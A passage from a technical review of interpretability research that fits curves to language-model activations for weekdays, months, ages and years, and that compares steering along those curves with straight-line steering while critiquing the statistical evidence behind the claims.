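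where c₁ is the curve for the mean and c₂ the curve for the standard deviation. The formula starts at the point the two curves share, then adds the change due to the mean and the change due to the spread. It is correct on the two curves by construction, so only combinations away from both can test it.

The researchers generated lists for such combinations and computed their true anchors. The predicted anchors were not arranged like the true ones. The researchers suggest that the mean and the spread interact, though other ways of splitting the activation into parts might still work.

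The model's task makes an interaction between the mean and standard deviation likely. In the formula, changing the mean from 500 to 400 produces the same displacement at every standard deviation, but the correct output changes much more when the standard deviation is small. The Hellinger distance between the two normal distributions is 0.98 at a standard deviation of 20, where they barely overlap, but 0.34 at 100 and 0.18 at 200. If the activations reflect these differences, the anchors for different means must be farther apart at smaller standard deviations, which a sum of two fixed curves cannot produce.

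So the curve for the mean is specific to lists with a standard deviation of 100. For lists with another standard deviation, an analyst would need to fit a new curve or cover the whole surface with anchors. With ten means and ten standard deviations, the surface needs 100 anchors, while two crossing curves need 19.

### Path lengths and the scale of years

A different way to check the curve is to plot distance along it against distance between values. Under the assumptions of Modell and colleagues, the two are proportional, so the plot should be a straight line.

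The researchers estimated path lengths without a spline, using the same kind of shortest routes through nearest-neighbour links that they used to check the order of the years. This estimate doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them would destroy any agreement with the calendar. The method is vulnerable to short circuits, in which one false link between distant stretches of a curve makes many routes far too short. Modell and colleagues say one often has to remove such links by hand.

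For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2, path lengths did not grow in proportion to the number of years between two dates, even though the order was almost perfect. The researchers then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Path lengths and distances on this new scale had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. On the new scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the years after 1950 take up 69% of the total length.

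On the logarithmic scale, the point halfway along the curve from 1900 to 1999 represents about 1970, not 1949 or 1950. An analyst who interpolated dates by assuming that arc length is proportional to time would be off by about two decades there.

However, the correlation is not very sensitive to how the years are spaced along the curve. If the activations followed the logarithmic scale exactly, path length would still correlate at 0.93 with the plain difference in years. A six-fold change in step size lowers the correlation by only a few hundredths, because all the distances add up steps along the same ordered line. Modell and colleagues saw the mismatch in a plot, where pairs of recent years stood apart from pairs of early ones.

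The researchers also chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, and tested it on the same activations. A model released later would be a fairer test, because its scale should shift to match. For the 365 dates of the year in OpenAI's text embeddings, the original circular distance worked without such a change, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. Both results required first projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components. The researchers doubt that the discarded components are just noise, because those components often contain clear structure, so the match holds for a chosen part of the embedding.

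### How much of the correlation comes from order alone?

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the behaviour curve, rather than with the variable. They calculated these distances by adding up short steps, using Euclidean distance for the activation curve and Hellinger distance for the behaviour curve. They then repeated the comparison with straight-line distances between activations.

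| Variable | Anchors | Arc length on the activation curve | Straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The numbers are correlations with arc length on the behaviour curve. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry up to scale, and use this to motivate their steering experiments.

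For letters and ages, much of the agreement is automatic. The 91 anchors form 4,095 pairs, but every distance along an open curve is a sum of consecutive gaps between neighbours, and there are only 90 gaps. Long stretches contain many gaps in both spaces, so their lengths agree even if the individual gaps differ.

To see how strong this effect is, let every gap be an independent random number between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, drawn separately for each space. For n gaps whose standard deviations are v₁ and v₂ as fractions of the average, the expected correlation between the two sets of distances is roughly

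1 − 1.2(v₁² + v₂²)/n

For gaps in this range, v² is 1/12. The formula gives 0.998 for the ages and 0.99 for the letters, even though the two sets of gaps are unrelated. With gaps anywhere from zero to twice the average, the results are still 0.99 and 0.97. The observed 0.999 is higher than these figures. It could mean that the same gaps are long in both spaces, but it would also arise if the gaps were fairly even in each.

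The contrast with straight lines is no better evidence. If a model gave every age its own unrelated direction, with all 91 anchors equally far apart, and did the same with its outputs, a spline joining the anchors in order would have nearly equal gaps between neighbours in both spaces. Arc lengths in the two spaces would then correlate almost perfectly, while straight-line distances would all be the same and predict nothing. Points with no order at all would therefore produce a more extreme form of the pattern found for ages.

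Closed curves behave differently because distance is measured the shorter way round, so it can't exceed half the curve's length. The 0.89 for months shows that their gaps differ between the two spaces. On a flat circle with even spacing, straight-line distance would correlate with arc length at 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The observed straight-line correlations of 0.89 and 0.53 are well below that, so the anchors must be less regular than a flat, evenly spaced circle.

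Correlating the individual gaps would avoid the problem with correlating sums. For ages, this would mean correlating the 90 step lengths in activation space with the corresponding 90 in the outputs. Another control is to join the anchors in a random order, the same in both spaces, and measure the arc lengths again. If the correlation stays high, calendar or alphabetical order contributed little to the original result.

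### Choosing among candidate shapes

An analyst can also ask which of several shapes fits best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* introduces a method for this. The analyst chooses a formula d for the distance that two values would have on the proposed shape. For dates on a circle, with y running from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the formula is

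d = 2·sin(π·min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|))

which is the length of the chord between two points on a circle of radius 1. The method then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations x into three dimensions so that their distances match d as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ(|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

The score comes from activations that were not used to find W. It is called stress, and 0 is a perfect match:

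stress = Σ(|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Using new activations is essential, because W has thousands of adjustable numbers and could force a small sample into almost any shape.

The researchers compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a ring with distances counted in steps, and separate clusters. Each prompt described three people who did something at different times, then ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The times were calendar dates, durations, historical events, frequencies or hours of the day. They ran the search on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, mostly with two to three billion parameters, and fitted more than 60,000 projections.

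Different kinds of time fitted different shapes, including circles, lines and clusters, and the shape for each kind was consistent across models. Calendar dates, for example, formed a circle. The geometry also changed when the same sentences ended with a different cue, so a curve fitted for one question may be wrong for another.

The paper warns that the stress scores of different shapes are often close together. For example, if values are evenly spaced on a perfect semicircle, a straight line fits their distances with a stress of only about 0.01. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison over many divisions of the data and accepted a shape only if it had the best average score and differed significantly from every alternative. This test can show that a difference is reliable, but a reliable difference can still be small.

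A low stress also shows only that some projection of the activations has the proposed shape. For example, character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku lie along a twisting curve, but a linear probe read the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. A straight line would have a stress of roughly 0.015 on this curve, because W can keep the direction the probe reads and drop the other dimensions, which are needed to interpolate a full activation.

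The cluster hypothesis is also at a disadvantage in three dimensions, where at most four points can be equally far apart. Seven unrelated weekdays could not reach a stress of 0 even if the hypothesis were exactly right. The researchers report similar results with more dimensions.

### Averages and single activations

A curve that predicts average activations may still describe individual activations badly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* covers five ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each, it reports how many principal components capture 90% of the variance among the averages and how well a linear probe performs on new activations.

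| Quantity | Components for 90% of the variance among averages | Probe's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth, 0 to 10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

The average activations for table columns and bracket depth look equally tidy, but a probe can identify the column from a single activation almost perfectly and the depth only about half the time. The averages for indentation are less tidy than those for bracket depth, but its probe is much more accurate. The ranges also don't show the large gap between training and test accuracy. For bracket depth, the probe got at least 99% of its training examples right, probably because it learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.

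The averages for bracket depth also barely form a curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 is separate from them. If ten anchors coincided and one lay elsewhere, a single component would capture all the variance but give no information about the order of the ten. A spline would still have a separate segment between depths 4 and 5, but that segment could be smaller than the uncertainty in the anchors.

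The researchers also tested single activations. They replaced an activation's values along the three directions in which the averages vary most with those from a token with a different label. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 92% to 18% on table columns and from 50% to 15% on bracket depth. Swapping values along three random directions had almost no effect. So the directions found from averages matter for reading individual tokens, although three random directions out of thousands are a weak comparison. The experiment did not measure the model's output.

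An analyst could test the curve itself by finding the nearest point on it to each new activation and comparing that point's coordinate with the true value. The distance to the curve needs a separate measurement, because an activation can lie far from the curve even when the coordinate is accurate. In the earlier example of a weekday ring of radius 1 with a scatter of 0.3 in each of 100 dimensions, a typical activation lies about three radii away from the ring, and hardly any lie close to it. But only the scatter within the ring's plane affects the nearest point, and it shifts the angle by about 17°, or a third of a day. The nearest anchor would therefore still be the right day about 85% of the time.

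## What does a model do when its activation is moved along the curve?

When researchers move Llama's activation along the fitted curve from one day to another, its answers pass through the days in between, whereas the answers tend to jump when the activation moves along a straight line. This steering overwrites an activation during a run, so unlike the tests on averages and distances, it can show whether a position on the curve affects what the model does.

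### Two paths between the same two days

To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues start from the two anchors and construct two paths between them, with t running from 0 to 1:

straight path: (1 − t)·c(Mon) + t·c(Thu)

curve path: σ((1 − t)·u(Mon) + t·u(Thu))

The straight path interpolates between the two activations, while the curve path interpolates between their intrinsic coordinates and maps each result to a point on the spline, so it stays on the curve.

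They take 50 points along each path. For each point, they give Llama 3.1 8B a weekday question, replace the last token's activation at layer 28 with that point, and run the remaining layers. They record the probability of each day and the combined probability of all other tokens. They repeat this for 16 randomly chosen questions with various correct answers and plot the average. They test all 42 ordered pairs of different weekdays. For months, letters and ages, they test a random sample of 50 pairs.

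As the activation moves along the curve, the model's probability shifts gradually from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability often moves directly between distant days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the variable have more probability than any single value. The curved and straight paths differ in the same way for months, letters and ages.

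A further experiment on the larger Llama 3.1 70B made the questions harder by raising the number of days to add, up to 20. Sorting the anchors into four groups by this number revealed one ring per group, stacked into a bent cylinder. Steering around the rings of the first three groups, which go up to 15 days, still moved the output through the days in order, but the output was less certain in each successive group.

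### Why a straight path can jump

A simplified model of the last step shows how a jump can arise. Suppose each day's score is 10 times the inner product of the activation with that day's anchor, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As in the earlier example, each anchor has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the anchors one, two and three days away. At the Monday anchor, Monday gets a probability of 96%, and Sunday and Tuesday get most of the rest.

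| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday | 32% | 12% | 12% | 32% | 12% |
| Halfway along the curve from Monday to Tuesday | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

As the activation moves in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, each day's score changes at a constant rate. Tuesday's and Wednesday's scores stay below the higher of Monday's and Thursday's, so the most probable day switches directly from Monday to Thursday at the midpoint.

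This jump happens because the anchors also differ in four dimensions outside the plane of the ring, where each day is further from its neighbours. The bend of the ring alone would not cause it. If the anchors lay on a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint of Monday and Thursday would be close to the centre but on the side of Tuesday and Wednesday. The same scoring rule would give those two days 40% each, so the straight path would pass through all four days in order, though with little confidence in the middle. Llama has three more layers after layer 28, so the real calculation is more complicated, but a jump is not in itself evidence that the model uses a smooth ring.

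### A score for natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues want to know whether the outputs during steering resemble those the model produces on its own. They compare each output distribution p with the nearest point q on the behaviour curve, the spline through the model's average outputs for the seven days, using the Bhattacharyya distance

D(p, q) = −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes the distance zero, and it falls towards 0 as they separate. The naturalness score is the total of these distances over the 50 points of a path, averaged over the 16 questions and then over the pairs of values. A low score means the outputs stay near the behaviour curve.

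| Variable | Score along the curve | Score along the straight line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The last two columns divide each score by 50 and convert the result back into an overlap. The straight line scores 2.6 to 3.0 times as high as the fitted curve, and all four differences are statistically significant. In absolute terms, the outputs for weekdays and months stay close to the behaviour curve on both paths, while the outputs for ages are further from it even on the fitted curve.

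The evidence for ordered transitions comes from the plots of probability along the path, because the score doesn't test order. The score is based on the nearest point anywhere on the behaviour curve, so a path would score almost zero if its output switched instantly from a normal Monday answer to a normal Thursday answer, or if it left a normal Monday answer unchanged.

The behaviour curve is also an interpolation, since real outputs determine only seven points and a spline fills in the rest. Suppose the model were certain of every answer, so that its seven average outputs had no circular order. A spline through them in calendar order would still pass close to an even split between Monday and Tuesday, so that split would add only 0.02 to the score. An even split between Monday and Thursday would add 0.34, as much as an average weekday path along the curve accumulates over all 50 points. If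 the analyst had put Thursday next to Monday when joining the outputs, the split between Monday and Thursday would count as natural instead.

Llama's real outputs have a calendar order, but none of the 49 questions has "halfway between Monday and Tuesday" as its answer. The score therefore can't show that an even split between the two days is natural for the model. Comparing each steered output with the nearest output for a real question, instead of the nearest point on a spline, would avoid this problem.

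### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it. If the activation curve is the natural route to these outputs, the search should find a similar curve without using its shape as an input.

The method searches for a path in activation space along which the model's outputs are close to 20 target distributions between, say, Thursday's average output and Sunday's. The path is a cubic spline through 10 adjustable points. Each point has 32 coordinates, one for each of the leading principal components, and the rest of the activation keeps its value from the question. The search starts from the straight line between the two anchors and adjusts the 320 coordinates to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the outputs and the targets, averaged over 16 questions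 whose answer is the starting value.

To compare the result with the curve, they keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variance of the curve path. In these directions they measure the distance from each point of the optimised path to the nearest point of the curve path, and compute

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the curve path) / (sum of squared distances to the optimised path's own mean)

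An R² of 1 means that the optimised path lies on the curve.

| Variable | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search moved from the straight line towards the curve for all four variables, although its objective did not include the curve's shape. For months, letters and ages, the researchers did add a small penalty to keep the activation's length close to the anchors' lengths, because the search could otherwise drift to very large activations that produce the right outputs. They did not need this penalty for weekdays.

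However, the measure doesn't count departures from the curve in directions where the curve path barely varies. It also can't distinguish a smooth curve from a chain of straight segments. On a flat, even ring, straight segments from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday would have an R² of about 0.99 against the circular arc. The targets include the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a successful search has to find activations that produce those outputs. An R² of 0.77 suggests that these activations lie roughly where the anchors do, which is informative because many other activations might have produced the same outputs, but it doesn't establish the shape of the path between them.

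### Steering on a grid

The same contrast appears with two variables. In the random walks over nouns on a 5 × 5 grid, Llama predicts the next noun, so it should spread its probability over the neighbours of the current position. Wurgaft and colleagues overwrote the activation with points on the fitted surface and averaged the results over five walks. When they changed only one grid coordinate, the predictions moved smoothly along that row or column and hardly shifted along the other coordinate. When they moved the activation along the straight line between two anchors, the predictions jumped from one end to the other. The results were similar for the cylinder of 81 nouns, on which Llama gave over 80% of its probability to valid neighbours before steering.

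In both tasks, distances along the activation surface correlate at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding output surface. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation is 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. The grid's surface is therefore not strongly folded, but straight-line steering still produces clear jumps. This fits the small model above, in which the jump depends on how separate neighbouring anchors are, not on how much the shape bends overall.

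The grid experiment also shows that this kind of steering doesn't depend on associations from training, since the nouns get their positions only in the prompt. But the two coordinates come from the analyst, who fitted the surface to the known layout. They are useful for control, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represents row and column separately.

### A car on a hill

The network that predicts video of a car in a valley has three parts. An encoder turns a frame into 64 numbers, a recurrent unit combines these with the driver's action and a memory of earlier frames, and a decoder outputs the change that produces the next frame. Wurgaft and colleagues steer the encoder's 64 numbers in 20 steps, from the values for a car at position −0.4 to those for a car at 0.4, and examine the frames the network generates.

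When the activation moves along the curve, the car moves steadily up the hill. When it moves along the straight line instead, the car becomes blurred or ambiguously placed in the middle and then jumps to its destination. The frames drawn along the curve look like real frames of the positions in between. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that points between two values can represent intermediate values, although it consists of pictures for only one pair of positions. The fit also uses averages over 100 narrow bins, so the curve passes near dozens of these averages between −0.4 and 0.4. A stricter test would leave out a wide range of positions, refit the curve, and compare the frames it produces there with real ones.

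The numerical results are much weaker evidence. Distance along the activation curve correlates at 0.99 with distance along the behaviour curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance between activations. But "behaviour" here means a set of probabilities based on how far an activation lies from 128 points on the activation curve, not the network's drawing. Both distances therefore come from the same activations and the same fitted curve.

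The reverse test has the same problem. Over 30 pairs of positions, the straight line lay 2.22 units from the activation curve on average, and the optimised path 0.29. But a point's distances from 128 places on the curve are usually enough to locate it, and Wurgaft and colleagues chose 128 positions partly so that the search would have a locally unique solution. Searching for activations that give the same probabilities as points on the curve is therefore close to searching for the points themselves. As a control, they replaced the targets with the shortest route through the space of probability distributions. The optimised path then left the activation curve, so the search doesn't return the curve for every target.

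### Steering the mean of a distribution

In the experiment with lists of random numbers, Sarfati and colleagues examined how steering the mean affects the spread of the model's predictions. They took last-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and steered them towards 500, aiming to keep the standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations in a straight line, halfway towards the anchor for 700, produced predictions centred on 500 but with a much larger spread. Steering along the spline through the nine anchors kept the spread much closer to 100. They show these results in a plot and don't give figures for the widening in their main text.

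One might expect widening from any mixture of two distributions. If the model's prediction at the midpoint were half the distribution around 300 and half the one around 700, its standard deviation would be 224. But averaging activations isn't the same as averaging probabilities. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and a linear map remain before the softmax. If we ignore the normalisation, the midpoint activation averages the logarithms of the two distributions. For two exact normal distributions, the exponent then contains

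½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 200²

and because the last term is constant, the result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. Straight-line steering would then have no side effect at all.

So the widening must come from the normalisation or from predictions that are not quite normal distributions, and a tiny departure from normality is enough to cause it. Suppose each prediction is a normal distribution except that 1% of its probability is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999. The midpoint then has a standard deviation of about 190, because the distribution centred near 300 gives far more probability to numbers near 700 than a purely normal one would, and vice versa. The same departure means that the log probabilities no longer change in proportion to the mean, so the activations that produce them can't lie on a straight line.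 If this happens in Llama, the bend in the activations and the side effect of steering both result from the probabilities the model assigns to unlikely numbers.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar contrast when they steered with probe vectors instead of anchors. Adding a multiple of the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 made the predictions less like normal distributions with the right spread. The right multiple is also hard to choose, because a probe vector has no natural length. Following a spline through the probes kept the spread steady while the mean rose, but only from about 300 to 500.

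### How much of the activation each method replaces

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation for the straight path. For the curve path, they replaced only its 64 leading principal components and kept the rest of the activation from the question. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from the amount replaced rather than the path. Keeping more of the original activation might, for instance, do less damage to whatever else the model needs for a normal answer.

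This objection matters little for weekdays and letters. If the principal components come from the same questions that the steering uses, as the description implies, 64 of them are enough to capture all the variation among the 49 weekday questions or the 48 letter questions. The part of the activation left unchanged is then the same for every question and anchor, so both methods effectively replace the whole activation. The straight line still scores 2.7 times as high as the curve for weekdays and 2.9 times as high for letters. The objection matters more for ages, where 909 questions can vary in many more than 64 directions.

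A separate group ran a comparison in which both paths replaced the same 64 components. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same four tasks and the same layer, but with many rewordings of each question. Their main subject is a method that learns a path without labels, and they include the straight line and the spline as baselines. These two came out almost level:

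| Variable | Score, straight line | Score, spline | Probability of the target at the end of either path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 5% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 13% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 6% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 14% |

The scores are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so they are comparable only within the table. At face value, they suggest that the curve has no advantage once both methods change the same part of the activation.

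But the tie is weak evidence, especially for weekdays, because steering had so little effect in this experiment. If neither path changes the output much, their scores will be similar whatever route they take. Even at the end of the path, where the activation should represent the target day, the model gave that day a probability of only 5%. The most probable token was a weekday at 4% of points on the straight line and 5% on the spline. For months and ages, the target was at least the most probable token at the end of every path, and the straight line scored slightly better than the spline.

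The description is also inconsistent. Oozeer and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B in one place and the base version in another. One of their tables lists the straight path as having 4,096 dimensions, but their main text says both methods replace the same 64 components. The identical probabilities at the end of the two paths support the main text. The two sets of results remain hard to reconcile. Running both paths on the original and reworded questions, with the same model and the same replacement, would show which difference matters.

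### Straight segments between neighbours

A path can follow the order of the days without being smooth, for example by running straight from Monday to Tuesday, then straight to Wednesday, and so on. This is the natural baseline for any claim about the curve itself, because it uses the same anchors in the same order but requires no assumption about how the activations bend between them. Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Oozeer and colleagues include it.

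In the small model with seven days, straight segments work nearly as well as the spline. Halfway along the segment from Monday to Tuesday, each of the two days gets 48%, compared with 49% on the spline, and the probability passes through the days in the same order. Real activations could behave differently because they pass through three more layers and a normalisation step. But if the days are evenly spaced around a ring, the midpoint between two neighbours lies close to the spline, so a large difference is unlikely.

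Any path that visits the anchors in order should also produce an ordered output. The Tuesday anchor is an average of activations that lead the model to answer "Tuesday", so writing it into layer 28 should produce that answer. A path through the anchors in the order Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Thursday would presumably produce those answers in that order. The clearest example is age, where a path from 36 to 91 passes 54 anchors on the way but contains only 50 points, so consecutive points are more than a year apart and the path tests the anchors much more than the curve between them.

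Wurgaft and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer the curve. They treat steering as a search for the cheapest path, where moving through regions with few natural activations costs more. If ρ is the density of activations at a point, one unit of distance there costs

1/√(αρ + β)

with positive constants α and β. Where activations line the whole curve, the cheapest path follows it. If they form seven separate clusters, though, the gaps between neighbouring days are as empty as the middle of the ring and cost the same. On a ring of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 units long and the route through Tuesday and Wednesday is 2.60. The straight line is then cheaper, unless the clusters are wide enough to nearly close the gaps. So this argument supports the curve only if natural activations already fill the spaces between the days. In the experiments, Wurgaft and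 colleagues steer along the spline directly and don't search for the cheapest path under this cost.

### Steering close to the output

By layer 28 the model has already computed its answer, so the activation at the last token mostly prepares for the next word. Moving it along the curve shows that activations like those for Tuesday produce outputs like those for Tuesday, but it can't show how the model arrived at Tuesday.

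The tasks also tie the variable to the output as directly as possible, since the words the model outputs are the variable's values. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing traits such as sycophancy, whose effect would be spread over a whole reply rather than revealed by any single token. They also say that controlling intermediate quantities is an open problem, for example an object's shape when the model needs it to predict the object's weight. Steering at an early layer, where the model still has to use the day to work out an answer, is a harder test of the points between the anchors.

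## Do points between the anchors stand for intermediate values?

Points between the weekday anchors probably don't stand for intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's activation around the weekday curve at layer 2, which left nearly the whole network to process the result, and the outputs changed in steps. They also tried three kinds of text that might produce activations between two days, but none did so to any great extent. Variables such as temperature, which do have values between the anchors, may behave differently, but the tests on them are much less strict.

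The assumption that points between the anchors stand for intermediate values needs evidence from both ordinary inputs and steering. If the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday stands for midnight, sentences about late Monday evening should produce activations near it, and moving an activation there should make the model more likely to predict a late hour. If the point instead stands for indecision between the two days, the phrase "Monday or Tuesday" should produce activations near it.

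### The case for a continuous week

Engels and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary inputs, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the activations at layer 30 of Mistral 7B in the plane where the plain day names form a ring. The early phrases lay slightly towards the previous day and the late ones slightly towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that the model can map intermediate quantities to their expected place on the circle. Their evidence is a plot without a control phrase unrelated to time, and they did not test whether the shift affects the output.

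In another experiment, they moved Mistral's activation at layer 5 over a grid of positions, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius, and recorded which day the model scored highest as the answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But the highest-scoring day is always one of seven, so a map of the results would look much the same whether the model represented the days as a continuous ring or as seven separate sectors.

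The other evidence that these points stand for intermediate values is the gradual shift in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues found when steering near the output. A blend of two separate states would also produce a gradual shift, because only a few layers remain to turn the activation into scores. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, an account of the same experiments, describes the model's natural outputs as seven clusters.

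Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) offer broader but weaker support in *MAxBench*, a benchmark that compares ten ways of locating a concept in activation space. For weekdays and years, one of these was a spline through the anchors. They picked random points on the spline, nearly all of which lay between anchors. They blended each point into the model's activation while the model continued a neutral prompt, then checked whether the text was about the concept. The spline did about as well as the best methods, so points between anchors still lead to text about days or years. But this doesn't show that the points stand for intermediate values, because a point between Monday and Tuesday passes the check even if the model writes about Monday.

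### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues steered sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", from 20 templates with all seven days, around the ring at the day's token in layer 2. To move a sentence about day s to the point u on the curve, they replaced its activation a with

a + σ(u) − c(s)

This intervention adds the difference between the target point and the anchor for the sentence's own day, and leaves everything else specific to the sentence unchanged. The researchers then read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop and the next-token probabilities.

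They chose these sentences because weekday arithmetic questions almost force the model to name a day, which could make it look discrete whatever its activations represent. The seven day names together have 74% of the probability at the answer in the arithmetic questions, but only 2% after the sentences.

As the activation moved around the ring in equal steps, both the output and the layer 28 activation changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. A graph of cumulative change against position therefore looks like a staircase with seven steps. The difference between the slow and fast rates of change grew through the later layers.

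Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother rise. The choice of sentences doesn't explain this difference, because it also appeared with the arithmetic questions. There, the researchers got a staircase when they steered the day's token at layer 2 and a smooth curve when they steered the last token at layer 28. A failure of early steering doesn't explain it either, because moving the day's token along the curve produced the right answer about 70% of the time, up to layer 14.

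Some discreteness at layer 2 is unsurprising, because each day name is a single token that enters the network as one fixed vector, and few layers have processed it by then. The more informative result is that later layers exaggerate the difference between days instead of preserving the intermediate position.

### Activation plateaus

Earlier studies, several co-written by Heimersheim, had found similar steps elsewhere. Small changes to a natural activation often have little effect on later layers. Researchers call the regions where this is true activation plateaus, and the output changes abruptly at the boundary between two plateaus. The steps get sharper when there are more layers between the place where researchers change the activation and the place where they read the result.

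Many layers with a mild effect are enough to produce a step. Let x be a position between Monday at 0 and Tuesday at 1, and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³, which pulls it a little towards the nearer end:

| Starting position | After one layer | After two layers | After four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
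| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The response still looks smooth after one layer but is close to a step after four. If Llama's layers behave similarly, steering at layer 28 would look smooth even if the later layers treated the week as seven separate states, because so few layers come after it.

### Seven minima

Plateaus also suggest a way to judge whether a stretch of the curve resembles natural activations. If natural activations lie where small changes have little effect, a stretch where small changes have large effects probably doesn't resemble them.

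Gupta and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the layer 28 activation changes with each number in the layer 2 activation:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(number i at layer 28) / ∂(number j at layer 2)

A small change δ at layer 2 changes layer 28 by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm of J, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the typical size of the response to a small change in a random direction, up to a constant factor. The sensitivity in a single direction t of length 1 is the length of Jt.

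The researchers computed the norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. In Llama, the norm has seven minima, one at each day. These minima extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

This table shows how many times more sensitive layer 28, or the equivalent depth in GPT-2 XL, is between the days than at the days:

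| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the anchors' six dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row shows the staircase again, measured differently. It would appear whenever later layers sort activations into days. The argument that the gaps are unnatural depends more on the other rows, because a plateau should be stable in every direction. In those rows the effect is only 9% to 14% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. The large effect along the curve barely influences the norm, because the curve's direction is one of 4,096. So there is strong evidence for steps in Llama and Mistral, but the sensitivity results are weak evidence that nothing natural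 lies between the days.

The day names themselves could also cause the pattern. They have little probability after these sentences, but their scores change a great deal during steering, and the main measure of the output consists of the seven day names plus one class for everything else. As a control, the researchers removed 14 day-name tokens before computing the probabilities. The changes became much smaller but the seven peaks remained, so the day names amplify the pattern without fully explaining it. In addition, the tokens whose scores rose and fell most regularly, seven times per turn, were not weekday words.

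Gupta and colleagues say it is still unclear what causes plateaus and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They also accept that the high sensitivity between days could be specific to the spline, but add that this would itself matter to anyone who interprets fitted curves.

Even if the model's output jumps from one anchor's value to the next along the curve, the points in between could still represent intermediate values. A thermostat that switches on at 18 °C responds in a step to a temperature that varies smoothly. Similarly, a model might represent 11 p.m. on Monday as a point between Monday and Tuesday, but treat it as Monday in a sentence where only the day matters. A fairer test would use a sentence where the hour matters.

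### The time of day

Gupta and colleagues first repeated the test of early and late phrases with numbers. They wrote sentences like "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days. In these sentences, the first principal component follows the clock and the next two contain the ring. The main clock direction is at 88° to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lies outside that plane.

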